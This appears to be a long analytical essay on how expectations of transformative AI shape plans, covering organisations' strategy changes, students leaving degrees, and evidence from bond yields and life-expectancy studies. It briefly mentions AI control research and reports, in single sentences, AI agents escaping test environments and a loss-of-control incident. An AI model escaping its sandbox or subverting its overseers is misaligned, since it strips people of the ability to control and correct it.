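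Urgent messages also spread whether or not they are true. In a passage she cut from her essay, Salamon suggests that people pass on claims of an emergency before thinking them through. She recommends being as suspicious of messages that demand a specific sacrifice as people already are of requests for money. One reader admitted finding emergencies attractive because they make every choice feel forced.

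Some mistakes are hard to undo. Benson-Tilsen would like someone to confront AI developers, in a way they could really hear, with the possibility that their success would kill everyone. He warns that this would take extraordinary skill and a clumsy attempt could make them less willing to listen to the next person.

Waiting for everyone to agree is also a bad rule, because it lets people who profit from delay block action. But a drastic proposal doesn't have to bypass other people's agreement. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, warned of a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months and called for a pause. He made his case in public, and the pause would happen only if companies or governments chose it.

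### When a named year passes

Ord notes that academics may hope people will hear a named year as a median, but most people hear it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. Even an accurate forecaster will often face such complaints, because the most likely year for transformative AI to arrive can still have a better than even chance of passing without it, as in Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast.

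Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that work on AI arriving early could look silly if it grew large and was presented confidently, and the AI then didn't arrive by the expected date. This might make it harder to get attention for AI that came later, although he thought people could guard against this.

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most prominent test so far. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Many people remembered only the title, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario explaining that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive. One of the team later said that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title.

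The note did not prevent the sort of coverage Ord feared. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline. Lifland and Kokotajlo then estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later raised the estimate to 75%.

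Nobody seems to have polled the public about its trust in the authors. Press coverage and other experts' reactions are a rough guide, and they show no general loss of trust by November 2026. In September, iDNES.cz's *Bill Gates tvrdí, že šéfové technologických firem bagatelizují hrozbu umělé inteligence* (2026) noted that the scenario relied on autonomous AI agents and that real agents had since escaped their test environments. After METR's study, Mother Jones found that some former sceptics had partly changed their minds.

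In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than *AI 2027* projected, and that the gap is growing. But he calls the forecasters honest and competent, so he has lost more confidence in their charts than in them.

The main test of the forecast will come at the end of 2027. It gives that year again, with more confidence than before, and if the predicted events don't happen by then, critics will be able to cite two failed predictions. A deliberate slowdown would make the forecast harder to judge, because it assumes there won't be one.

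Religious groups that set dates for Judgment Day faced a similar problem. Mowshowitz adds in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that believers often made poor decisions even given what they believed. AI forecasters can at least publish probabilities and revise them. Some people in the field think the risk to their reputation is too small to justify hiding their views, which would also damage trust. A commenter on *how i hope the ea community will respond to the ai bubble* expects some loss of credibility, but thinks even a 10% chance that current methods lead to AGI justifies the work.

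Campaigners must also choose when to ask for action. Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, has argued that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when it matters most. Elmore thinks nobody can time this well, and that people will turn to the idea in a crisis only if they already know it. Another commenter quoted Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, who points out that US presidents tend to gain influence when they win votes in Congress. That supports asking early for something winnable, but it is weak evidence about campaigns that keep losing.

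### Telling speed from haste

A team that wants to move faster can write down everything the faster plan leaves out. If the list contains only waiting, duplicated forms and work that nobody will use, the team should go ahead. If it contains a control group, a reviewer, several nights' sleep or the agreement of people who will bear the consequences, the team would be hurrying, and it has to show that the time saved is worth the loss and that someone could notice and correct a mistake before it did much harm.

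Some cuts are hard to classify in advance. Coefficient Giving, for example, now requires fewer approvals for most grants. Whether that was speed or haste depends on how often the extra approvers stopped bad grants. A funder could find out by making grants under the new rules and then putting a random sample through the old process. If the old process approved all of the first 20, it might still have stopped as many as 14% of all the grants. If it approved all of the first 60, the funder could be fairly confident that the share was below 5%.

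## What people and organisations did when their timelines changed

We mostly have to learn how timelines affect plans from what people and organisations wrote when they changed course, because nobody can rerun the past few years with different AI forecasts. Organisations write these statements partly for their supporters, and may leave out awkward reasons such as a failed project. People who saw the same forecasts and carried on as before rarely publish anything, so we can't tell from the statements what share of people changed their plans.

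### A careers charity turns to AGI

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also produced advice on many others. On 20 March 2025, its chief executive announced a change in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025). The charity thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, so it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to AGI. It expected to release no new articles on unrelated topics for the foreseeable future, and hoped others would start careers services for fields such as biosecurity and nuclear security.

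The decision probably affected many people outside the charity. In a 2024 survey of the effective altruism community, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, a larger share than for any other factor (80,000 Hours, 2025).

This mainly changed what the charity's advice covered, not how quickly it had an effect, since careers advice about AI can take as long to have an effect as any other careers advice. The clearest move towards quicker results had come two years earlier. The charity had run a headhunting service from 2018 to January 2021, then paused it, partly because early data suggested that advising people was more cost-effective. It restarted the service in 2023, partly because staff thought transformative AI had become more likely to arrive soon, which made programmes with quick effects more appealing. They also knew more candidates by then, and there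 were more jobs to fill.

By September 2025, the service had carried out 491 searches, and staff knew of 24 placements where a search had made some difference. At two to five hours a search, that is roughly 40 to 100 hours of work per known placement. This time should fall, because a newer version that uses language models can take as little as five minutes of a person's time. There may also be placements that staff haven't heard about.

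Other changes at 80,000 Hours had different causes, though they look like responses to short timelines. It cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million because paid adverts weren't attracting enough promising people for the money. Its podcast switched to video in late 2024, before the organisation shifted its focus to AGI, and much of the podcast's later growth came from YouTube.

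The early results are good by 80,000 Hours' own measures. Its video about *AI 2027* had 5.1 million views by September 2025, and people had already spent more than twice as many hours on the charity's content that year as in all of 2024. But the charity suspects that its YouTube audience is less engaged than its other audiences, and viewing hours don't measure how many people changed careers. 80,000 Hours also warns that the review is more positive than a fuller one would have been.

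The charity did keep at least one slow project. In 2024 it had decided to publish its career guide with Penguin Random House, and it went ahead after the turn because the text was nearly ready and it already had a book deal. Benjamin Todd's book came out in May 2026. In an interview about it, which Qureshi (2026) summarises, he describes three timelines that a career might have to fit:

- Companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030.
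- Bottlenecks, such as slower growth in computing power, delay automated research until the early 2030s.
- Current methods run out and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

Todd has changed his own plans too. He told 80,000 Hours that the case for working directly on AI, instead of building the effective altruism movement, grew stronger as timelines shortened. This fits the theory, because a movement that can switch causes is most valuable when nobody knows which cause will matter, and it needs time to switch.

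He also recommends donating to groups that can use money now. METR, for example, had about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. At that rate, finishing them all would take about four to eight years, which is too long for his first timeline. A donor's money would therefore help most if METR could use it to hire people quickly.

### Planning for four years in 2023

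In 2023, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research decided to act as if he had four years before AI progress meant he should do something substantially different, and three more before AI had transformed the world beyond recognition. He called the first period the *midgame* and the second the *endgame*, when companies would know they were building transformative systems. He expected the midgame to last longer than four years, but used the shorter figure as a hedge.

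Shlegeris compared himself to a first-year university student, for whom each month is about 2% of the degree. That is enough to matter but still leaves room to explore. He planned to spend about 70% of his effort on his midgame work and 20% on learning things with no immediate benefit. He also planned a little low-effort preparation for the endgame, such as asking people at AI companies whether his ideas about working with them made sense. He had felt exhausted and rushed for much of the previous year and guessed that this had made him less productive.

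His four years end in 2027, when the AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher. If that forecast is right, the date he chose as a precaution will prove more accurate than his median. By his definition, the endgame may have already started. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in 2026 that there was a 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028, and Todd has heard similar views from people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

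Shlegeris had hoped to develop techniques that AI companies could adopt without further help from him. In December 2023, he and his colleagues published a paper on *AI control*, which means getting useful work safely from AI systems that might be trying to subvert their overseers. AI control has since become an established part of safety research.

He had been unsure whether Redwood should still exist in the endgame, when he might do more good at an AI company. Its recent grant of more than $70 million over two years suggests that it isn't about to close. We can't tell how much the four-year figure changed his work, because the plan was mostly to continue his research at a sustainable pace.

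Someone in animal advocacy also responded to his plan, asking whether campaigns that take 15 to 20 years, such as those for cage-free eggs, might end up having no effect. The commenter asked if advocates should try to do as much good as possible in the seven years Shlegeris allowed before AI arrived. Another reader suggested using those years instead to influence what happened afterwards, by preventing AI from spreading factory farming to other planets.

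### From research to a call for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, made a more drastic change. It had spent most of its history on technical research into making smarter-than-human AI safe. MIRI (2024) explained that it had changed its strategy in 2023 and now expected to prioritise policy and communications over research. Its main goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

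MIRI's timelines were short, but not short enough to explain this on their own. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast put AGI 9 years away and the mean was 14.6 years. At a constant hazard rate, a nine-year median gives a five-year project a 68% chance of finishing before AGI arrives, so a research programme with good prospects would still have been worth continuing.

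Shorter timelines were one of several causes of MIRI's change, and it might have made the same change without them. In December 2020, more than two years before GPT-4, MIRI judged that the research push it began in 2017 had largely failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then made some staff more pessimistic about how much time was left. Meanwhile, politicians and the public were taking the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. When its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum on AI in 2023, the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

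At least one person at MIRI disagreed, arguing in a footnote to the announcement that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. They also expected persuading AI companies and building scientific consensus to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years. Both sides wanted results within a few years, and they disagreed partly about which work would produce them. One reader of the announcement expected the change to do net harm, because they thought MIRI would fail in politics but succeed in discouraging people from technical research.

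The switch took time. A member of MIRI's communications team told Roko, a forum user, that it was a large part of why 2024 had looked quieter than 2023. If transformative AI had been three years away, a quiet year would have used up a third of the remaining time.

At the end of 2024, MIRI still had reserves for about two years and hadn't held a fundraiser since 2019 (MIRI, 2024), so a shortage of money doesn't explain the decision. Its savings let it change direction without first finding donors who agreed with the change.

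The results so far are mostly publicity. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list in 2025. According to MIRI (2025), several members of Congress said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. MIRI also drafted an international agreement, and a Canadian parliamentary committee invited Bourgon to testify. MIRI acknowledged that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence and that it didn't know how much action the talks with policymakers would lead to.

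MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2025 fell short of its $6 million target, raising just over $1.8 million plus $1.6 million in matching funds. MIRI had said beforehand that it didn't know how many of its earlier funders would support the new work.

MIRI wanted the money partly to restore two years of reserves, which it said would make it easier to start long projects. It was saving for such projects even though it thinks superintelligence would kill everyone by default. It also planned to respond more quickly to the news in 2026 and produce less new material. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes one result, a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch.

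### A public research programme drops part of its plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) changed its government-funded Safeguarded AI programme because AI had advanced faster than the agency expected. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA planned to fund mathematical tools and, separately, a machine-learning organisation to develop AI that could use them. It opened the first round of bids for that organisation on 2 April (*Safeguarded AI*, 2025).

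Less than eight months later, the agency announced that it had cancelled the competition, shortly before second-round applications were due. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. When a colleague suggested stopping immediately, he agreed. This saved public money, though the applicants had probably done much of the work on their bids.

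In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new director, Ammann, writes that £18 million meant for the machine-learning work went to the mathematical tools instead. Dalrymple also wanted to apply those tools to cybersecurity, partly because "we need to make an impact sooner" and feedback comes faster in information technology.

However, most of the tools are still a long-term investment. Ammann compares the programme's most ambitious aim to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind many later databases. She expects the most important applications to come after the programme ends in 2027. ARIA therefore responded to shorter timelines by dropping work that AI would soon make unnecessary and putting more into a slow project. This makes sense if AI systems will use the tools, because the tools could then be most valuable once AI is highly capable. But the tools may be ready too late to influence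 how people use such systems.

Politics also contributed to the redesign. The programme had hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only inside verified safeguards. Ammann says timely agreement had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. By May 2026 it had committed all the money for tools but not all that for applications, so it is too early to judge the new plan by its results.

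### Students who left their degrees

In August 2025, Forbes reported on students who had left Harvard or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) because of advanced AI. Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, said she was worried she might not live to graduate. She took permanent leave and became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. Adam Kaufman left Harvard to work at Redwood Research. His brother, roommate and girlfriend also took leave from Harvard, and all three went to OpenAI.

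There are five known cases, four of them from one small social circle. There are certainly others, but no reliable count exists. All five people also had an opportunity to leave for. Students have long left good universities for exciting jobs, so an attractive offer may have mattered as much as a forecast. Anyone still on temporary leave can also return, so leaving is less risky than it sounds.

Many more students worried about AI than left college because of it. In a survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates that Shikoh Hirabayashi and colleagues published in 2024, half worried that AI would harm their job prospects, and about 40% thought extinction risk from AI should be as urgent a global priority as pandemics and nuclear war. If the sample was representative, that 40% amounts to well over 2,000 of the college's roughly 7,000 students. A student who fears extinction might leave to work on AI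 safety, while one who fears unemployment might stay to improve her qualifications.

Measuring how much timelines affect plans would require surveying the same people about both, preferably before and after a large change in forecasts. MIRI polled its researchers on their timelines, but its announcement doesn't say whether those with the shortest timelines were the most eager to leave research. Coefficient Giving's 2024 internal survey, from which Trevor Levin adapted his leverage estimates, covered staff's beliefs about the value of work but not whether they had changed what they did.

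A useful survey would also have to be fairly large. If 30% of people with short timelines had changed their plans, compared with 20% of people with long ones, researchers would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, they couldn't assume that the timelines came first. Someone who takes a job in AI safety spends more time with people who expect AGI soon, and may adopt their forecasts. The survey would have to follow people over time to show whether their timelines or their plans changed first.

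### Did plans change back?

If people base their plans on forecasts, they should speed up when the forecast dates move closer and slow down when the dates move further away. Kokotajlo's forecasts are a small test of this, since they moved later around the end of 2025 and earlier again in April and November 2026.

80,000 Hours also moved its dates later but kept its strategy. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) originally called AGI by 2030 plausible. It now refers to AGI "within the next decade", a change that a footnote dates to January 2026. The charity now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it doesn't give either period more than a 50% chance.

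A forum user, untanglerfish, had anticipated this problem and asked 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to returning to its original focus if its short timelines proved false, for example if AI investment fell below a certain amount or models failed a particular benchmark by 2030. The charity had already said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but that its threshold for changing course would be fairly high. Its statement doesn't list any specific signs.

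A small change in a forecast can reasonably leave a plan unchanged. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2030 fell from 40% to 30%. A project that pays off in 2030 would need to be 1.4 times as good as one that pays off immediately, instead of 1.7 times. Only projects between those two figures would become worth starting. The choice between AI and other causes depends even less on the exact date, since a problem that arrives in 2033 can still be the most important one to work on now.

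Changing back is also expensive. By September 2025 the charity had hired people for the new strategy, redesigned parts of its website and started a video channel. But if an organisation speeds up when forecasts shorten and doesn't slow down when they lengthen, its plan will end up suited to the shortest timeline it has ever believed.

So far the record is consistent with such a ratchet, but it is a weak test because the forecasts moved later by only a few years, and Kokotajlo's moved earlier again within months. The charity's advice became more urgent in October 2026, when Rob Wiblin appealed to staff at AI companies. Toby Ord moved in the other direction when he reconsidered writing another book, but he did so after re-examining the argument, not because of new evidence that AI was further away.

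### Asking for more time

Some people have responded to short timelines by trying to lengthen them. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, asking for the option of a slowdown. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reported in its 1 August newsletter that more than 1,000 employees had signed.

The request resembles the fallback that MIRI proposed in 2024. If governments weren't ready to stop AI development, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop it later. This ability is valuable even if nobody uses it, because building it in an emergency might take too long.

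A slowdown would help every unfinished project. Suppose the hazard rate is 30% a year, and a slowdown cuts it to 10% for two years before it returns to 30%. The chance that a five-year project finishes in time rises from 17% to 28%. Without the slowdown, the team would have to finish about 17 months early to have the same chance. But one person can sometimes shorten her own project, while a slowdown depends on many companies and governments. She can also do both, since signing a letter calling for a slowdown takes a few minutes and leaves the rest of her plan unchanged.

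The number of signatures is weak evidence that people changed their plans because of their timelines. An employee who doesn't expect AGI until 2040 could still want a slowdown after seeing AI agents escape human control. In its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute mentioned the letter alongside a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI. In its updates that autumn, MIRI linked the growing public debate to a series of incidents with rogue AI, calls from AI company chief executives and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

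Political changes can also make people act sooner, even when their forecasts stay the same. Some career advice from the summer of 2026 tells people in AI policy to rethink their plans every few months, because a proposal that officials ignored in March might get a hearing in August. Someone who follows that advice may drop a two-year project because she has a better chance of influencing a law this year, even if she still expects transformative AI on the same date.

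## What savings, schooling and market data show about shortened horizons

People's saving and schooling decisions can be better evidence of shortened horizons than the reasons they give for changing plans. Someone who expects to be dead or very rich in ten years has little selfish reason to save for retirement. If many people expected this, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

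In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that markets did not expect transformative AI soon. Inflation-adjusted interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it.

They preferred interest rates to share prices because explosive growth and extinction should both push rates up. Extinction would make shares worthless, but growth could raise or lower their prices, since higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. Some leading AI companies also had no publicly traded shares.

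### From expected growth to interest rates

The academic version of the argument, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, starts from a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it, and σ measures how willing they are to shift spending between years. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30%, the threshold Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, gives 31%.

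The risk of extinction raises ρ, but a modest risk has little effect on how much people save. Suppose a woman has $100 to divide between this year and next, with no other income, and each doubling of a year's spending is equally valuable to her. If she is sure to survive, she saves $50. If she has a 10% chance of dying before next year, she saves $47. Even with a 50% chance of dying, she saves $33, because she will need the money if she lives.

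Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth by comparing ten-year real interest rates with professional forecasters' growth forecasts for the same ten years. They measured real rates using inflation-linked bonds where these existed, and surveys of expected inflation for a larger group of countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point.

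Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in rates. The researchers also left out cases where expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, so applying their result to a jump of almost 30 points relies heavily on the theory. In their 2023 draft, they claim that higher growth expectations cause higher rates, but they had not finished testing this with data on new patents.

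### How short a timeline a low rate rules out

In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded on 31 March, Halperin said the 30-year US real interest rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He thought monetary policy probably explained most of the rise since the pandemic. He concluded that investors were not confidently predicting 30% growth, but said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5%.

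Suppose AI has a probability p of making savings worthless to their owners before a bond matures in T years, either through extinction or by making everyone extremely rich. The bond is then worth 1 − p times its previous value, and its annual yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/T.

| Chance that savings become worthless before the bond matures | Rise in a 10-year real yield | Rise in a 30-year real yield |
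|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 75% | 13.9 points | 4.6 points |

Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gave about a 73% chance of transformative AI within ten years. If transformative AI made savings worthless, that forecast would add at least 4.4 points to the 30-year yield, which is more than the whole yield in March. Investors as a group therefore didn't both share his forecast and expect transformative AI to make savings worthless. Under the same assumption, Ord's median of 2038 would add at least 2.3 points, leaving less than half a point for everything else that affects interest rates. But a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years would add only 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from other influences on bond prices.

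### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how interest rates changed when companies released new AI models, rather than how high rates were. If investors think AI could transform the economy, news about AI should affect even government bonds, which have no direct connection to the industry.

The first version of their study covered releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields on both ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds fell around these dates. At some maturities they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and yields were still lower six weeks after the release.

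Many other events move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates, keeping the number in each year the same. They then adjusted for having tested many bonds. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, the p-value was 0.039. This means that random dates would produce a result at least as extreme about 4% of the time. For 30 days on either side, the p-value was 0.13, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker.

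They also divided the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved earlier (17 dates) or later (13 dates) around the release. Yields fell significantly around the first group of dates, with adjusted p-values of 0.007 for the shorter period and 0.040 for the longer one. Yields did not change significantly around the second group.

The pattern doesn't depend on any single release, including GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 and could have skewed the result. But leaving out two or three dates can make the result statistically insignificant. More than half of the releases were in 2025, many only weeks apart, so the sample contains less independent evidence than 30 dates would suggest.

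### Why good news about AI might lower yields

The fall in yields is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts if a new model makes investors expect faster growth. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, the average release either lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. (A mixture of the two would also fit.)

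These figures become hard to believe when multiplied by 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points a year, which is at least half of normal US growth. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.9 points, so it must have been at least 2.9% beforehand. A 2.9% yearly chance adds up to 59% over 30 years, and few investors can have believed that before ChatGPT came out.

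Andrews and Farboodi can also rule out reduced fear of extinction as the only cause. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same proportion. But the price of long-term ordinary bonds rose relative to inflation-linked ones.

Other explanations depend on who benefits from AI. In Caleb Maresca's model, AI automates most human labour and affects households differently. According to his abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may shift wealth towards people who own risky assets. People who buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer even as the economy grows, which gives them more reason to save. A worker who owns no shares and expects to lose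 her job to AI is in this position.

In another model, by the economist Ricardo Caballero, AI makes wealthy households richer, and they save much of the gain. Both models fit a finding in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Daniel Björkegren. Yields fell around releases of closed AI models, which their developers control, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This may be because open models would spread the gains more widely, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

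In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron also question whether falling yields are bad news for growth. They propose that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in its price.

The two main studies can both be right about how seriously investors take AI. Investors might see a small chance of transformative AI arriving soon and revise that estimate over time, which would be enough to move yields by a tenth of a point but not to raise them to 10%. The studies are harder to reconcile on which direction AI expectations push interest rates. If Maresca is right, rates could stay low even if investors expected an AI boom, and Chow and colleagues' argument would fail in the case of growth.

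Their argument is stronger for extinction than for growth, because a higher risk of death raises interest rates in every type of model they reviewed. They acknowledge that growth might not raise rates if AI keeps creating new goods that people badly want, since money would then remain valuable however rich people became. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the related objection that "economic growth" isn't a single thing.

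High interest rates wouldn't prove that people had stopped caring about the future either. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households expect their wealth when AI arrives to determine their share of AI labour. One-year rates rise to 10–16% even though households are competing to build up that wealth. Data on individuals can help show whether shorter horizons make people invest less.

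### Schooling when life may be short

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age and is eventually fatal. Each child of an affected parent has about a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. This is close to a natural experiment, because chance determines which of these children will have shorter lives.

In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) compared people who had started with the same risk of carrying a mutation that shortens life. Those who had the mutation completed less education and job training than those who didn't. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1.0, so a 10% shorter life expectancy went with about 10% lower attendance. In a 2012 working paper, Oster and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.40 for completing college.

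By these estimates, if the disease cuts life expectancy from 80 to 60, attendance falls by roughly 25% and completion by 10%. The effect may be larger for people who find out early. In their review of this research, Chow and colleagues report that people who learned sooner that they carried the mutation were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Some of the difference might come from the disease itself, since early symptoms can include trouble thinking.

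Studies of rising life expectancy support the same conclusion. Chow and colleagues describe research in Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment reached different places at different times. As life expectancy rose, people saved more and spent more on education. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, and each extra year of life expectancy led to about 3% more years of education.

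### Saving and the fear of nuclear war

Nuclear war is more like an AI catastrophe, because it threatens everyone at once and nobody knows when it might happen. Russett and Slemrod report in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* that at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans thought there was at least a 50% chance of a world war within ten years. By 1989, 29% did.

The two researchers used telephone surveys from April and October 1990, with 431 respondents. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving money rather than running down their savings. They had also increased their saving less and planned to save less in future. Russett and Slemrod found that these links remained after they controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. (Chow and colleagues' draft gives the opposite result for this survey, apparently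 by mistake.)

This is weaker evidence than the Huntington's study because chance did not determine how much each person feared war. A person who is pessimistic about war may also be pessimistic about her job or her bank, and the controls may not capture all of that. Evidence on whole countries has a similar weakness, because many other things changed during the Cold War. An earlier paper, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986), added measures of the nuclear threat to a standard model of US saving. Russett and Slemrod considered their survey results broadly consistent with the evidence over time and across countries.

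### From a death date to an AI timeline

A person with the Huntington's mutation knows roughly how long she is likely to live, and that wages and prices will carry on as usual. Someone with a short AI timeline doesn't know how long she will live or what will happen to wages and prices. AI might kill her, make her rich or take her job, and only the first two give her a reason to save less. A degree could also become worthless if AI does the work it prepares her for, or more valuable if it gets her one of the remaining jobs.

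None of these studies changed anyone's beliefs about AI, but researchers could try to do so by adapting another study from Malawi. In that study, researchers gave people accurate information about life expectancy, which many had underestimated, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock. Researchers could similarly show forecasts of short AI timelines to one randomly chosen group and long timelines to another, then compare their saving, course enrolments and job applications a year later. They should also vary whether the forecasts emphasise extinction, abundance or unemployment, because the same date could lead people to save less in one case and more in another.

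Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the short forecasts raised people's estimated risk of death by ten percentage points and lowered their saving from 50% to 47% of their money, as in the example of the woman with $100. If saving rates typically differed between people by about 20 points, researchers would need roughly 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They would need more if some participants didn't believe the forecasts.

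Even a clear result would show only how people invest for their own benefit. A woman who skips college because she expects to die young gives up earnings she might never have enjoyed. If she trains as a safety researcher, much of the benefit goes to other people, and it could be greatest in the years she is worried about. Some of the students who left Harvard and MIT for AI jobs did so to work on AI safety, so their leaving doesn't simply show that they were investing less in the future.
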